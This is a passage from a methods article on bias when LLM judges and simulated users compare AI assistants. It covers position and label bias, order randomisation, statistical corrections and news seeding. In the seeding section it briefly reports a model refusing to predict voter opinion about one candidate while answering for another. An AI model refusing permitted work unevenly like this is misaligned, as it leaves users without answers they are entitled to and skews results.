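Shuffling the transcripts is not enough if each assistant keeps its label, because the judge may favour a label. Zheng and colleagues repeated their swap test with different names for the two assistants. With the usual names, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases and the second in none. With the new names, it favoured the first in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4 hardly changed, favouring the first answer in 30.0% of cases with the usual names and 28.7%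 with the new ones.

If the team comparing assistants A and B shuffled the transcripts but left the heading "Assistant A" on every transcript from A, a judge like Claude-v1 would still favour A, whatever the order. If the team instead put that heading on whichever transcript came first, each assistant would be called "Assistant A" equally often, and shuffling would balance the effects of both name and position. *PRISM-X* assigned its letters this way, so the 44.9% may partly reflect a preference for the letter A, which cannot be separated in the data from a preference for the first position.

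Drawing the labels independently of the positions separates the effect of the label from the effect of position. This is useful for understanding a simulator but unnecessary for a fair comparison. In either case, the labels should reveal nothing about the assistants. Names such as "baseline" and "new version", or the models' real names, could bias the simulator towards one assistant regardless of what the assistants wrote.

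### The order of the conversations

When a simulated user holds its own conversations, both the order in which it talks to the assistants and the order in which it later sees the transcripts can be randomised. In the example with 500 personas, the simulator always talked to A before B. Randomising only the order of the transcripts would leave the order of the conversations fixed.

The order of the conversations can matter if the conversation with A is still in the simulator's context when it talks to B. The simulated nurse may then ask B a sharper question because A has already explained the basics, or skip a question that A has answered, so A and B are in effect tested with different users. The easiest solution is to start each conversation in a fresh context containing only the persona and the topic. The conversations can then run in any order, or simultaneously, and only the order in which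 the transcripts are shown still needs randomising.

Some studies need the simulated user to remember earlier conversations, such as those that imitate a customer trying one service after another. The team should then randomise the order of the conversations and the order of the transcripts at judgement separately. With two assistants, this gives four combinations, each assigned to 125 of the 500 personas. If both stages used the same order, the team couldn't tell whether assistant A won because the user met it first or because its transcript came first.

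In *PRISM-X*, the simulator wrote to the four assistants one after another in every turn. Kirk and colleagues report only one position for each assistant, so the order of writing may have contributed to the stronger bias after GPT-4o's own conversations. Those four conversations may also have been more alike than a real person's, which would have left GPT-4o with less to base its choice on apart from position.

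### What to record

For every judgement, the team should save the persona, the random seed, the assistant in each position, the label it had there, the simulator's answer exactly as written, and the translated answer. They should also save the exact version of the model and the prompt. If the conversations also had an order, they should record it separately.

With this record, the team can make two quick checks. They can count how often each assistant appeared in each position, which reveals a faulty shuffle. They can also count how often each position won, regardless of which assistant was there. With four options and 500 judgements, an unbiased simulator should give each position between about 21% and 29% of the wins. The team can't make either check if the file contains only the winners' names, because nobody can reconstruct the orders afterwards.

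### How much the bias varies between judges

In measurements from 2026, position bias differed greatly between models, in both direction and size. Except in *PRISM-X*, these measurements used model judges without a persona, but a simulated user that ranks transcripts does the same task.

Zhang and colleagues had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders, with random sampling turned off as far as possible. The table covers only the verdicts that changed when the order was reversed.

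| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

All three judges leaned towards the second position, whereas GPT-4o in *PRISM-X* leaned towards the first. The estimates of $\beta$ were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At these values, if two summaries were equally good and ties are ignored, the judges would pick the summary shown first about 1%, 24% and 45% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek's estimate is compatible with no bias.

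Averaging the three judges' verdicts from a single fixed order would still favour the second summary, because all three are biased towards it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining different judges cancels out their biases, which could work for judges biased in opposite directions.

Larger and newer models also change their verdicts when the options are reordered. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The judges could choose either answer or a tie, and the prompt told them to choose a tie when uncertain. Swapping the order of the two answers still changed 31.4% of verdicts on average, and 24.4% for the most consistent judge.

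These percentages include random inconsistency as well as position bias. The two options in each pair were also very similar, as in the 2023 test, so assistants that differ more clearly should produce fewer reversals. Consistent with this, the judges changed 28.9% of their verdicts when a label marked the advertisement as sponsored and 33.9% when there was no label, perhaps because the label made the advertisement's placement easier to notice.

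Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. Answer A won the majority on 21 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is unlikely to be chance, and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini, which could easily be. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position. However, the paper also describes a random order in every trial, and it is unclear whether "A" refers to the answer shown first or to one particular answer. If it refers to a particular answer, GPT-4o-mini may have judged those answers to be better regardless of position. With 29 questions, the gap between the two judges is also too small to show that they differ.

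If Yagubyan's interpretation is right, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position in this study and the second position in Zhang and colleagues' study. The direction of the bias would depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so a team couldn't correct its results by subtracting a published bias figure for its model.

Sana and colleagues found much less bias. GPT-5.2 gave each of the five positions between 17.9% and 22.4% of the first places, where an even split would be 20%. In 15,000 rankings, chance alone would rarely move a share by more than about 0.7 points, so a slight bias probably remained. The gap between the highest and lowest shares was 4.5 points, compared with 37.7 points for GPT-4o after its own conversations. GPT-5.2 is a newer judge, but its task was also easier in some ways. It compared answers to a single question instead of whole conversations, and one of the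 five models had received no fine-tuning and came last on every measure. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

A team can measure its own simulator's position bias in a small pilot. Each of 200 personas holds two separate conversations with the same assistant, then sees them in random order and chooses the better one. Without position bias, the conversation shown first should win between about 43% and 57% of the time, so a share outside that range suggests bias. Showing the same conversation twice is less informative because a judge may recognise the copies and declare a tie, as all the judges in Zheng and colleagues' study did with identical answers. The pilot needs repeating whenever the model, the prompt or the number of options changes.

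## What order randomisation leaves behind and how to correct it

Because random ordering leaves each judgement distorted, the measured preference is weaker than the simulator's real one, and detecting it takes more judgements.

### How position weakens a preference

Suppose the simulator prefers assistant A to assistant B by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, and coming first adds 1.5 to either assistant. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, A's chances of winning are

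$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(0.4 + 1.5) = 87.0\%$$

$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(0.4 - 1.5) = 25.0\%$$

If a coin toss decides the order, A wins 56.0% of the time on average. Without position bias, it would win $\sigma(0.4) = 59.9\%$ of the time. Randomisation always keeps A ahead in this model, but position bias still reduces A's edge over an even split from 9.9 points to 6.0.

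The table repeats the calculation for other position effects. The last column shows how many single judgements, each on a different pair, give an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level.

| Position effect | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 47.5% | 59.3% | 225 |
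| 1.5 | 87.0% | 25.0% | 56.0% | 545 |
| 3 | 96.8% | 6.9% | 51.8% | 5,800 |

With a position effect of 1.5, a study needs about 2.7 times as many judgements as it would with an unbiased simulator. On the same scale, Zhang and colleagues' estimates are about 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both in favour of the second position.

The loss is smaller when there are more options and the differences between them are clear. In *PRISM-X*, the personalised model led the prompted one by about 18 points in people's preferences among four assistants. If those preferences were subject to the position bias GPT-4o showed after its own conversations, the lead would shrink to about 16 points under random ordering.

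Shrinkage can also create differences between groups. Suppose the simulator has the same preference on every topic, but its position effect is 0.5 for short factual conversations and 3 for long emotional ones. A would win 59.3% of the factual conversations and 51.8% of the emotional ones, and the team might conclude that A is worse at emotional support.

Position matters most when the options are close in quality. With a quality advantage of 4 instead of 0.4, A would win 99.6% of the time when first and 92.4% when second. This may be why models show so little position bias on exam questions, which have a right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer choices changed only 0.5–6.2% of frontier models' answers. The close preference judgements that Ai and colleagues studied changed far more often, so a low figure from an exam is weak evidence of how a model will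 choose between two similar assistants.

### What a second judgement adds

Judging a pair in both orders ensures that each assistant comes first exactly once. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be A's chances of winning when first and second, and $\bar{p}$ their average. For two calls to the simulator, the variance of A's measured share is

$$\text{two pairs, random order: } \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{2} = 0.123$$

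$$\text{one pair, both orders: } \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{4} = 0.075$$

The second figure is 39% lower. The calculation assumes that being shown first always adds the same amount, that the two judgements of a pair are independent, and that A's advantage is the same for every persona. Under these assumptions, showing A first to exactly half the personas gives the same reduction with one judgement per persona.

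Real personas differ, so judging one pair in both orders can be less efficient than using the same two calls to judge different pairs in random order. A second verdict from the same persona adds less information than a verdict from a new one. Suppose that, without position bias, half the personas would pick A 92% of the time and the other half 17%. With the same position effect of 1.5, judging one pair in both orders gives a variance 22% higher than judging two different pairs.

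However, a new persona also needs two new conversations, while a second judgement reuses the existing transcripts. With 500 personas already simulated, also judging each pair of transcripts in the reverse order lowers the variance by about 70% if the personas all share the same preference, and by about 40% if they are as divided as in the second example. The second judgement is usually worthwhile when conversations are expensive.

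Comparing reversed requests with identical repeats separates position effects from randomness. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated political science studies with models. Sending an identical request again changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases, while reversing the order of the options changed it in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. The average bias towards the second option was 3.6 percentage points in the first study and almost zero in the other. Scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, so the reversals hardly affected the overall scale.

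The same averaging works with more options. For questions with four answer options, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) averaged the model's probabilities over the four orders of a Latin square.

A rating scale can't be shuffled freely, but it can be reversed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) kept the numbers in place and reversed the labels, so that the number that had meant "unlikely" now meant "likely". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used the reversed scale for half its samples and converted those answers back. With the small model in that study, reversing the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the two versions balances this effect, but a model that always chose the same place on the scale would get an average exactly in the middle, whatever the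 question.

### When the two orders disagree

The cautious rule described by Zheng and colleagues counts a win only if the same assistant wins in both orders. In the example with a position effect of 1.5, 1,000 pairs would produce about these results:

- A wins both times: 217 pairs
- B wins both times: 98 pairs
- the verdicts disagree: 685 pairs.

If each disagreement counts as half a win for A, its share is 56.0%, the same as from simple averaging. If the team drops the disagreements, A wins 69.0% of the remaining pairs. The first figure is below the unbiased 59.9% and the second is well above it, so a report should state how many disagreements there were and how it treated them. A better estimate under the model is half the logarithm of 217/98, or about 0.4, which recovers A's original advantage if that advantage is the same in every pair.

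The tie rule also discards how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being the better answer when A comes first and a 45% chance when it comes second. The verdicts disagree, so the rule records a tie, although the average probability of 67.5% favours A.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much this information improves a judge's accuracy. Their judge could choose either answer or a tie. On a benchmark of human-labelled preferences, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% when they combined its two final verdicts, counting each tie as half a point, and 73.1% when they averaged its probabilities over the two orders before choosing a verdict. The two methods give the same result whenever the verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the verdicts differed.

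The gain is much smaller for a stronger judge. In a similar test without a tie option, GPT-4o improved from 89.7% to 90.5% when it gave its verdict without first explaining it. For Llama, choosing a winner in every close case raised accuracy but also raised the average squared error, because some nearly even choices were now given full confidence. Reporting the averaged probability instead avoids this.

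Many commercial models return only text, so the team can't average their probabilities. Instead, the team can run each order several times and count how often each option wins. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy for such models, and that telling them the order is random does not remove the bias.

When a model's choice changes with the order of the options, it is sometimes indifferent between them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model forced to choose between two equally attractive outcomes may always pick the first, or always the second. Averaging both orders records this as a 50–50 preference, and preference models built on the averaged answers predicted new choices better than those built without averaging. A tie can therefore be the right record for a single pair. The most damage occurs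 when a strong position effect turns thousands of slight preferences into ties.

### Adding a position term

A team that has already collected judgements in random order can estimate the position effect and remove it from the reported shares. It fits a choice model in which each option $i$ has a quality $q_i$ and each position has its own effect $b$:

$$P(i \text{ comes first in the ranking}) = \frac{\exp(q_i + b_{\text{pos}(i)})}{\sum_j \exp(q_j + b_{\text{pos}(j)})}$$

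The team sets one quality and one position effect to zero as reference points. After fitting the model, it sets all position effects to zero and recalculates the shares. In the two-option example, the corrected share is 59.9%, the same as without position bias.

The correction restores the size of the preference but not all the lost precision. With 500 judgements, the 95% interval around the corrected share is about 54% to 65%, whereas it would be about 56% to 64% for a simulator without position bias.

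The result also depends on the model being right. If position matters more for long transcripts than short ones, a single position effect will correct some judgements too much and others too little. The team can check for this by estimating the effect separately for short and long transcripts. Kirk and colleagues similarly fitted separate position effects for people and simulated users, though they used them to measure the bias rather than correct the shares.

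Even a perfect correction yields only the simulator's own preference. Whether real people share it is a separate question that needs human data.

### Ratings collected in a fixed order

A study that started with a fixed order can sometimes be corrected if it later switched to random ordering. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Each worker rated five responses to a task from 1 to 9, and a rating of at least 7 counted as a success. Until February 2026 the survey showed the responses in a fixed order, which produced 12,640 ratings. The randomised version produced another 48,205.

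To adjust the ratings, Mertens and colleagues first use a regression to estimate the average difference between the two versions of the survey and the effect of each position, allowing the position effect to differ between versions. They then shift each fixed-order rating by the estimated difference and a correction for its position, leave the randomised ratings unchanged, and count the successes again.

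The main question was how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The table shows the slope, which is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long.

| Ratings used | Slope |
|---|---|
| Fixed order only | −0.361 |
| Random order only | −0.243 |
| All, without adjustment | −0.269 |
| All, with adjustment | −0.263 |

The gap between the first two slopes is larger than chance would normally produce, but order may not be the only cause, since the two versions also ran at different times. The adjustment barely changes the combined result, mainly because four-fifths of the ratings were already randomised. It is also crude near the threshold because ratings are whole numbers. Any downward correction turns a 7 into a failure, while a 6 still fails after an upward correction of 0.9.

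The study's conclusion, that success declines only gently with task length, holds in every row. These raters were people, but the same method would work for simulated users. It would not work for a study in which each assistant always had the same position, because there would be no way to separate the effect of position from differences in quality.

### Training a judge on swapped examples

The corrections so far leave the judge unchanged. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) criticised the tie rule for this, calling it a compromise that doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable. They trained smaller models to reproduce GPT-4's judgements and added copies of the training examples with the two answers and their scores swapped. A model that relies on position will be wrong on one of the two versions, so training pushes it to rely on the content.

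| Result of reversing the order | Ordinary training | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 73.5% | 78.9% |
| Favoured the first answer | 19.8% | 15.3% |
| Favoured the second answer | 6.7% | 5.8% |

The swapped examples helped, but the judge still favoured the first answer far more often than the second, and agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. More data and a larger model each helped more. Without swapping, increasing the training set from 3,500 to 100,000 examples raised the share of consistent verdicts to 82.6%, and using a model nearly five times as large raised it to 85.2% with only 3,500 examples.

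*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows a similar partial improvement. Models trained to choose where a photograph was taken gave the same answer in three random orders for 66–80% of images, compared with 55–57% for their base models. The paper also mentions a strong position bias in GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model. A team that trains its own simulator should therefore add swapped examples, which takes little effort, and still randomise the order when using it.

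### Opinions that disappeared after shuffling

In the two-option model, a simulator with no preference ends up at 50% under random ordering, however strong its position bias. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found something close to this in survey answers. They gave 43 language models, without personas, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, education and health insurance. They then compared the probability each model gave to each answer with how common that answer was in the US population.

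All the models favoured the answer labelled "A", especially the smaller ones, though they seemed to differ considerably when the answers were in their original order. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

The researchers then asked each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders if there were too many, and averaged the results. Models without instruction training gave nearly equal probability to every answer, regardless of model size or question. Most of the earlier differences between these models had come from answer order. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but on average they were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but it was nearer to the census than to equal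 probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Newer simulated people answer less evenly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) paired personas with opinion questions and ran each of 100 pairings 50 times. In 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time. Repetition alone can't show whether such an answer depends on its content or its position, since a simulator that always picked the first option would be just as consistent. Persona studies that changed the order suggest that sensitivity to it depends on model size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tried four orders and found that models with 7–8 billion parameters were sensitive to them, while models with at least 70 billion were stable.

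*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the most direct recent test, had personas played by GPT-6-sol answer questions from human surveys on the environment and low birth rates, once with the options in their original order and once in a random order for each persona. Across seven questions, the simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 31 percentage points in the original order and 33 in random order.

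Unlike the models of 2023, these personas still had strong opinions after shuffling, but their opinions didn't match the population's. On a housing question in the original format, 98.8% of personas put one policy among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of people. Randomising the order can't bring the results much closer to people's when order explains so little of the error.

### The missing fixed-order comparison

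*PRISM-X* had no fixed-order trials, so it can't show how much closer randomisation brought the simulated results to people's. Experiments would have to measure how much position bias matters compared with the simulator's other errors, and the answer may differ across assistants and simulators.

An experiment to answer it would use the same personas and transcripts and change only the order. One group of runs would show every persona the four assistants in a fixed order, and another would draw a new order for each judgement. The first group needs several fixed orders, because a single one might put people's favourite first and look better than randomisation by luck. The team would then compare each run with real people's choices, checking the error in each assistant's share and whether the same assistant was chosen most often.

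Each condition also needs repeated runs, so that random variation isn't mistaken for an order effect. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) provides a template, although it randomised the order of questions rather than answers. It gave 1,141 simulated people the same questionnaire three times in a fixed order and once in an order randomised for each person. The average error against a human survey fell from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, but every bias stayed in the same direction.

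Researchers may be able to make a rough version of the comparison with existing data from *PRISM-X*, without new conversations or participants. With 24 possible orders, each occurred by chance in about 77 of the 1,855 trials, and each assistant came first in about 464. If the released files record the order of every trial, researchers could treat the trials with the same order as a small fixed-order study and compare its errors with those from the same number of randomly selected trials.

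## Seeding conversations with current events

Kirk and colleagues recommend seeding conversations with current news to cover subjects that nobody would otherwise raise. Reordering the transcripts cannot show how an assistant handles those subjects. Their data clearly show that people and simulated users talk about different things, but it is much less certain that news seeds bring a study's results closer to those from real people.

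### Different subjects under the same instructions

In *PRISM-X*, people and GPT-4o received the same instructions, for example to discuss something controversial in their community. To compare the topics people and GPT-4o chose, Kirk and colleagues turned every opening message into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and used a clustering algorithm to group similar messages, regardless of who had written them. GPT-5.4 then named each group from its most distinctive words and most central messages.

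Simulated users dominated the groups about long-running policy debates, while other groups contained only people's messages. The groups with only people's messages covered abortion, immigration to the UK, Israel and Palestine, and the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. Kirk was killed in September 2025, the month of the experiment and long after GPT-4o's training data ended.

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much users differed from one another. They embedded everything each user wrote in a conversation and calculated the cosine distance between every pair of users in the same domain. This distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the two sets of distances:

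$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{human}}(x)\right|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of pairs whose distance is at most $x$. $D$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It was above 0.90 in all four domains. A value of 0.90 could mean, for example, that 94% of simulated pairs but only 4% of human pairs were closer than some particular distance. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most and the simulated ones stayed tightly clustered.

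These distances reflect style as well as subject. The simulated users all wrote in a similar, polished style, which brings their embeddings closer together even when their topics differ. The groups of opening messages are therefore better evidence of a topic gap than $D$.

### When a topic gap changes the result

A topic gap distorts the overall result only if people's preference between the assistants depends on the subject. Let $p_k$ be the share of conversations about topic $k$ in which users prefer assistant A, and let $w_k$ be the share of all conversations that are about that topic. If the simulator judges correctly within every topic, the remaining error in A's overall share is

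$$\sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{sim}} - w_k^{\text{real}}\right) p_k$$

Suppose 8% of real conversations are about recent news, and A wins 35% of those and 62% of the rest, or 59.8% overall. Simulated conversations that never mention the news would put A's share at 62%, an error of only 2.2 points. But seeding every conversation with news would put it at 35% and wrongly show A losing. Most conversations with assistants are about work, study or everyday problems, so a team estimating A's overall share should leave most conversations unseeded.

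The subject of conversation seems to have mattered little in *PRISM-X*. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between the four domains in how strongly people preferred the fine-tuned models, which may help explain how GPT-4o could rank the assistants almost correctly while discussing different topics. However, the domains were broad, and all four assistants came from the same family of models. The subject would probably matter more when comparing an assistant that can search the web with one that can't.

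### What a news seed can and cannot repair

Kirk and colleagues attribute the missing subjects to gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge and to safety training, though they did not test these causes separately. Another possible cause is that a language model asked the same question many times tends to repeat a few likely answers.

News seeds address missing knowledge more directly than the other causes. GPT-4o can't bring up an event that happened after its training unless someone tells it about the event. An article supplies the facts but usually not how a retired nurse in Leeds feels about them, so the simulator still has to guess her opinion from what it learned about similar people and earlier events.

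GPT-4o has plenty of information about abortion, so safety training is a more likely reason for the topic's absence. Seeding helps here because the simulator no longer has to choose the subject, and a list of long-running controversies would work as well as news. The model may still refuse to discuss the subject it receives. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, report that Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict how favourably voters would view Kamala Harris but answered the same question about Donald Trump. A team should count refusals separately for each topic, because dropping the refused conversations can bring the topic gap back.

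Seeding only partly fixes the lack of variety. It spreads simulated users over more subjects, but users given the same subject may still say similar things about it. Some of the sameness in *PRISM-X* may come from running GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. The choice of model also affects variety. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a simulator trained on people's messages produced more varied conversations than GPT-4o given the same task instructions.

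Simulated conversations on a single topic may vary little. In *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026), a language model wrote 45 spoken conversations on one fixed topic, but the effective number of distinct conversations was only about 2.3. This rose to 3.8 when the model wrote five alternatives at a time and stated a probability for each. A team could use this method by asking the simulator for five possible opening messages about a headline and choosing one at random.

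### A seeding procedure

The following procedure suits the study with 500 personas and two assistants.

1. **Estimate how often people raise the news.** Label a few hundred real opening messages from the population of interest, taken from chat logs or a small pilot. If 40 of 500 are about recent events, the share is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 10%.
2. **Choose dated sources before seeing any results.** The sources should cover the countries and languages of the personas and a fixed period, such as the two weeks before the conversations. The nurse in Leeds would get British news, and a persona in São Paulo would get Brazilian news in Portuguese.
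3. **Sample topics by how often people raise them.** Newspapers may give a diplomatic summit far more space than people give it in their chats. Within each topic, draw headlines without replacement, so that none appears twice until the list runs out.
4. **Match topics to personas by probability.** If older people in the logs ask about health stories twice as often as younger people do, older personas should be twice as likely to get one. Giving every nurse a hospital story would turn the personas into stereotypes.
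5. **Write a short factual brief.** About 100 words can cover what happened, when, who was involved and what people disagree about. Some personas should get the whole brief and others only the headline, because real people differ in how closely they follow the news.
6. **Use the same opening message for every assistant.** The simulator writes the message once, and the team sends that exact text to both A and B. If A got a question about interest rates and B got one about a war, their scores would reflect the subjects as well as the assistants.
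7. **Save everything needed to repeat the study.** This includes the headline, source, date, brief, opening message and random seed. *CultureConverse* (2026), a simulation of users in East and Southeast Asia, uses a fixed random seed to choose the style of each opening message, so that other researchers can reproduce the same choices.

Seeding 8% of 500 conversations with news produces only 40 news conversations. If A wins 35% of them, the 95% interval is about 15 points either way, which is too wide for a firm conclusion about news. The team can instead seed 200 conversations, enough to report a separate result for news, and weight them at 8% in the overall share so they don't distort it.

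Seeding mainly takes extra human time. Checking 100 briefs at five minutes each takes about a day, and a new study needs new briefs. Seeds based on real people's posts take more work. *SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such seeds for conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. A language model screened posts from Reddit and StackExchange, two of the researchers checked and labelled them by hand, and a model turned the suitable ones into scenarios. This produced only 74 scenarios, and the team added 425 invented by a model.

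### How seeding goes wrong

**Too few headlines.** If all the news conversations are about one election, the study measures how the assistants handle that election and says little about news in general. Conversations about the same headline also provide less information than conversations about different ones. If $n$ conversations are divided equally among headlines, with $m$ per headline, they are worth about

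$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent conversations, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in picks that comes from differences between headlines. The table assumes 500 seeded conversations and a $\rho$ of 0.05.

| Headlines | Conversations per headline | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 19 |
| 10 | 50 | 145 |
| 50 | 10 | 345 |
| 100 | 5 | 417 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

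A simulator with a full news article in its prompt may open with a summary of the article, which gives the assistant facts that a real user would have left out. A real user might just ask whether the new fuel tax will affect an old diesel car. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* tended to repeat phrases from their profiles, so they would probably do the same with an article. Writing the brief as notes instead of full sentences should help. The team can also search the opening messages for runs of words copied from the brief and ask the simulator to rewrite those messages.

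An assistant whose training ended before the event may deny that it happened. This is a real weakness if the public version has the same limitation, but an artefact if the team has switched off web search that the public version has. Each assistant should therefore have the same tools in the test as in its public version. Adding the brief to the assistants' prompts would hide the weakness that the seed is supposed to reveal.

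If a team takes its headlines from one newspaper, the topics reflect an editor's preferences instead of the simulator's bias. Fixing the sources and the sampling rule in advance prevents the team from picking stories that favour one assistant, although the sources may still be unrepresentative. Repeating the study with headlines from a second set of sources shows how much the results depend on the sources. If assistant A wins 35% of news conversations with one set and 55% with the other, the team can't make a claim about how A performs on news in general.

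Even with varied headlines, simulated users may all react to each one in the same way. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that they also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Matching seed topics to groups could exaggerate those differences further.

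A higher diversity score doesn't rule out these problems. Seeding gives the conversations different words, which almost always moves their embeddings apart. When Tabarsi and colleagues compared several ways of generating dialogues, asking a model for many dialogues at once gave the highest embedding diversity, 0.41 compared with 0.30 for their own method. But those dialogues differed only superficially and followed almost the same pattern of interaction.

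### Starting from the person's own message

No published experiment appears to have compared news-seeded simulated users with both unseeded ones and real people. The closest test is a version of the *PRISM-X* simulation in which GPT-4o started from the real participant's opening message, then continued the conversations itself. Its first choice matched the person's about 32% of the time and τ was about 0.1, both almost the same as when it wrote its own opening.

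With the seed, the group-level correlation with people's preferences was 0.95, compared with 0.98 without it, and the base and prompted models swapped places in the ranking. This is weak evidence that seeding did harm, because with only four assistants the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.95 runs from −0.13 to 1.00.

The regression results that Kirk and colleagues report also allow a comparison by domain. The table shows the average τ in each.

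| Domain | Simulator's own opening | Person's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Values | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Something controversial | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The person's message helped slightly when the participant could talk about anything, where a simulator has the least guidance on the subject. In the other domains, the simulator did as well or better with its own opening. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, so with four comparisons, even the largest difference, for values, could be chance.

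A person's real opening message should match their interests better than a headline a researcher chose, so the result is a reason to doubt that better topics alone would make this simulator much better at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o's judgement was also a limit, since τ was only 0.22 even when it read the person's complete transcripts, where every conversation was about the right subject.

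The experiment tested opening topics in general, and many of the messages had nothing to do with current events. When one did, GPT-4o had to continue the conversation from the person's words alone, without any account of what had happened. The assistants also lacked this information because they were built on Llama models from 2024. People's preferences hardly varied between domains, so correcting the topics could do little to improve the ranking of the assistants. A news seed with a factual brief could still help in a study where the assistants differ in how well they handle recent events.

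### Opinions about things the model has not seen

Surveys provide more evidence on whether a language model can predict people's views on new subjects. The most careful test is in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), which used an annual survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. GPT-4.1 played each of the 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025 and answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. Its prompt included the person's demographic details and their answers to 258 questions.

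The researchers registered the simulated answers in July 2026, before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. They then compared these answers with those of 1,161 residents. For each property in the table, they ranked the 22 questions by the simulated answers and by the human ones, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The last column shows how well two random halves of the human sample agreed.

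| Property of the question | Simulated and human rankings | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1 predicted the average answers fairly well. On a scale from 0 to 1, half of its predictions were within about 0.06 of the human average. Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19, so the model added information beyond the old survey data. But it also made some large errors on simple matters, such as predicting that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, when only 37.5% had.

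The new questions were mostly about familiar subjects, such as local shops, walking, housing and windows, which GPT-4.1's training data covered. The study therefore shows that a model can apply what it learned in training to a new question, which is easier than predicting reactions to an event missing from its training data. The correlation for political ideology was near zero, which would be worrying for news because news often divides people along political lines. But conservatives and liberals differed so little on these questions that even the two halves of the human sample agreed only weakly on how the two groups differed.

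The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. A seeded study could have the same problem if simulated users know the facts of a story but mostly share one opinion about it.

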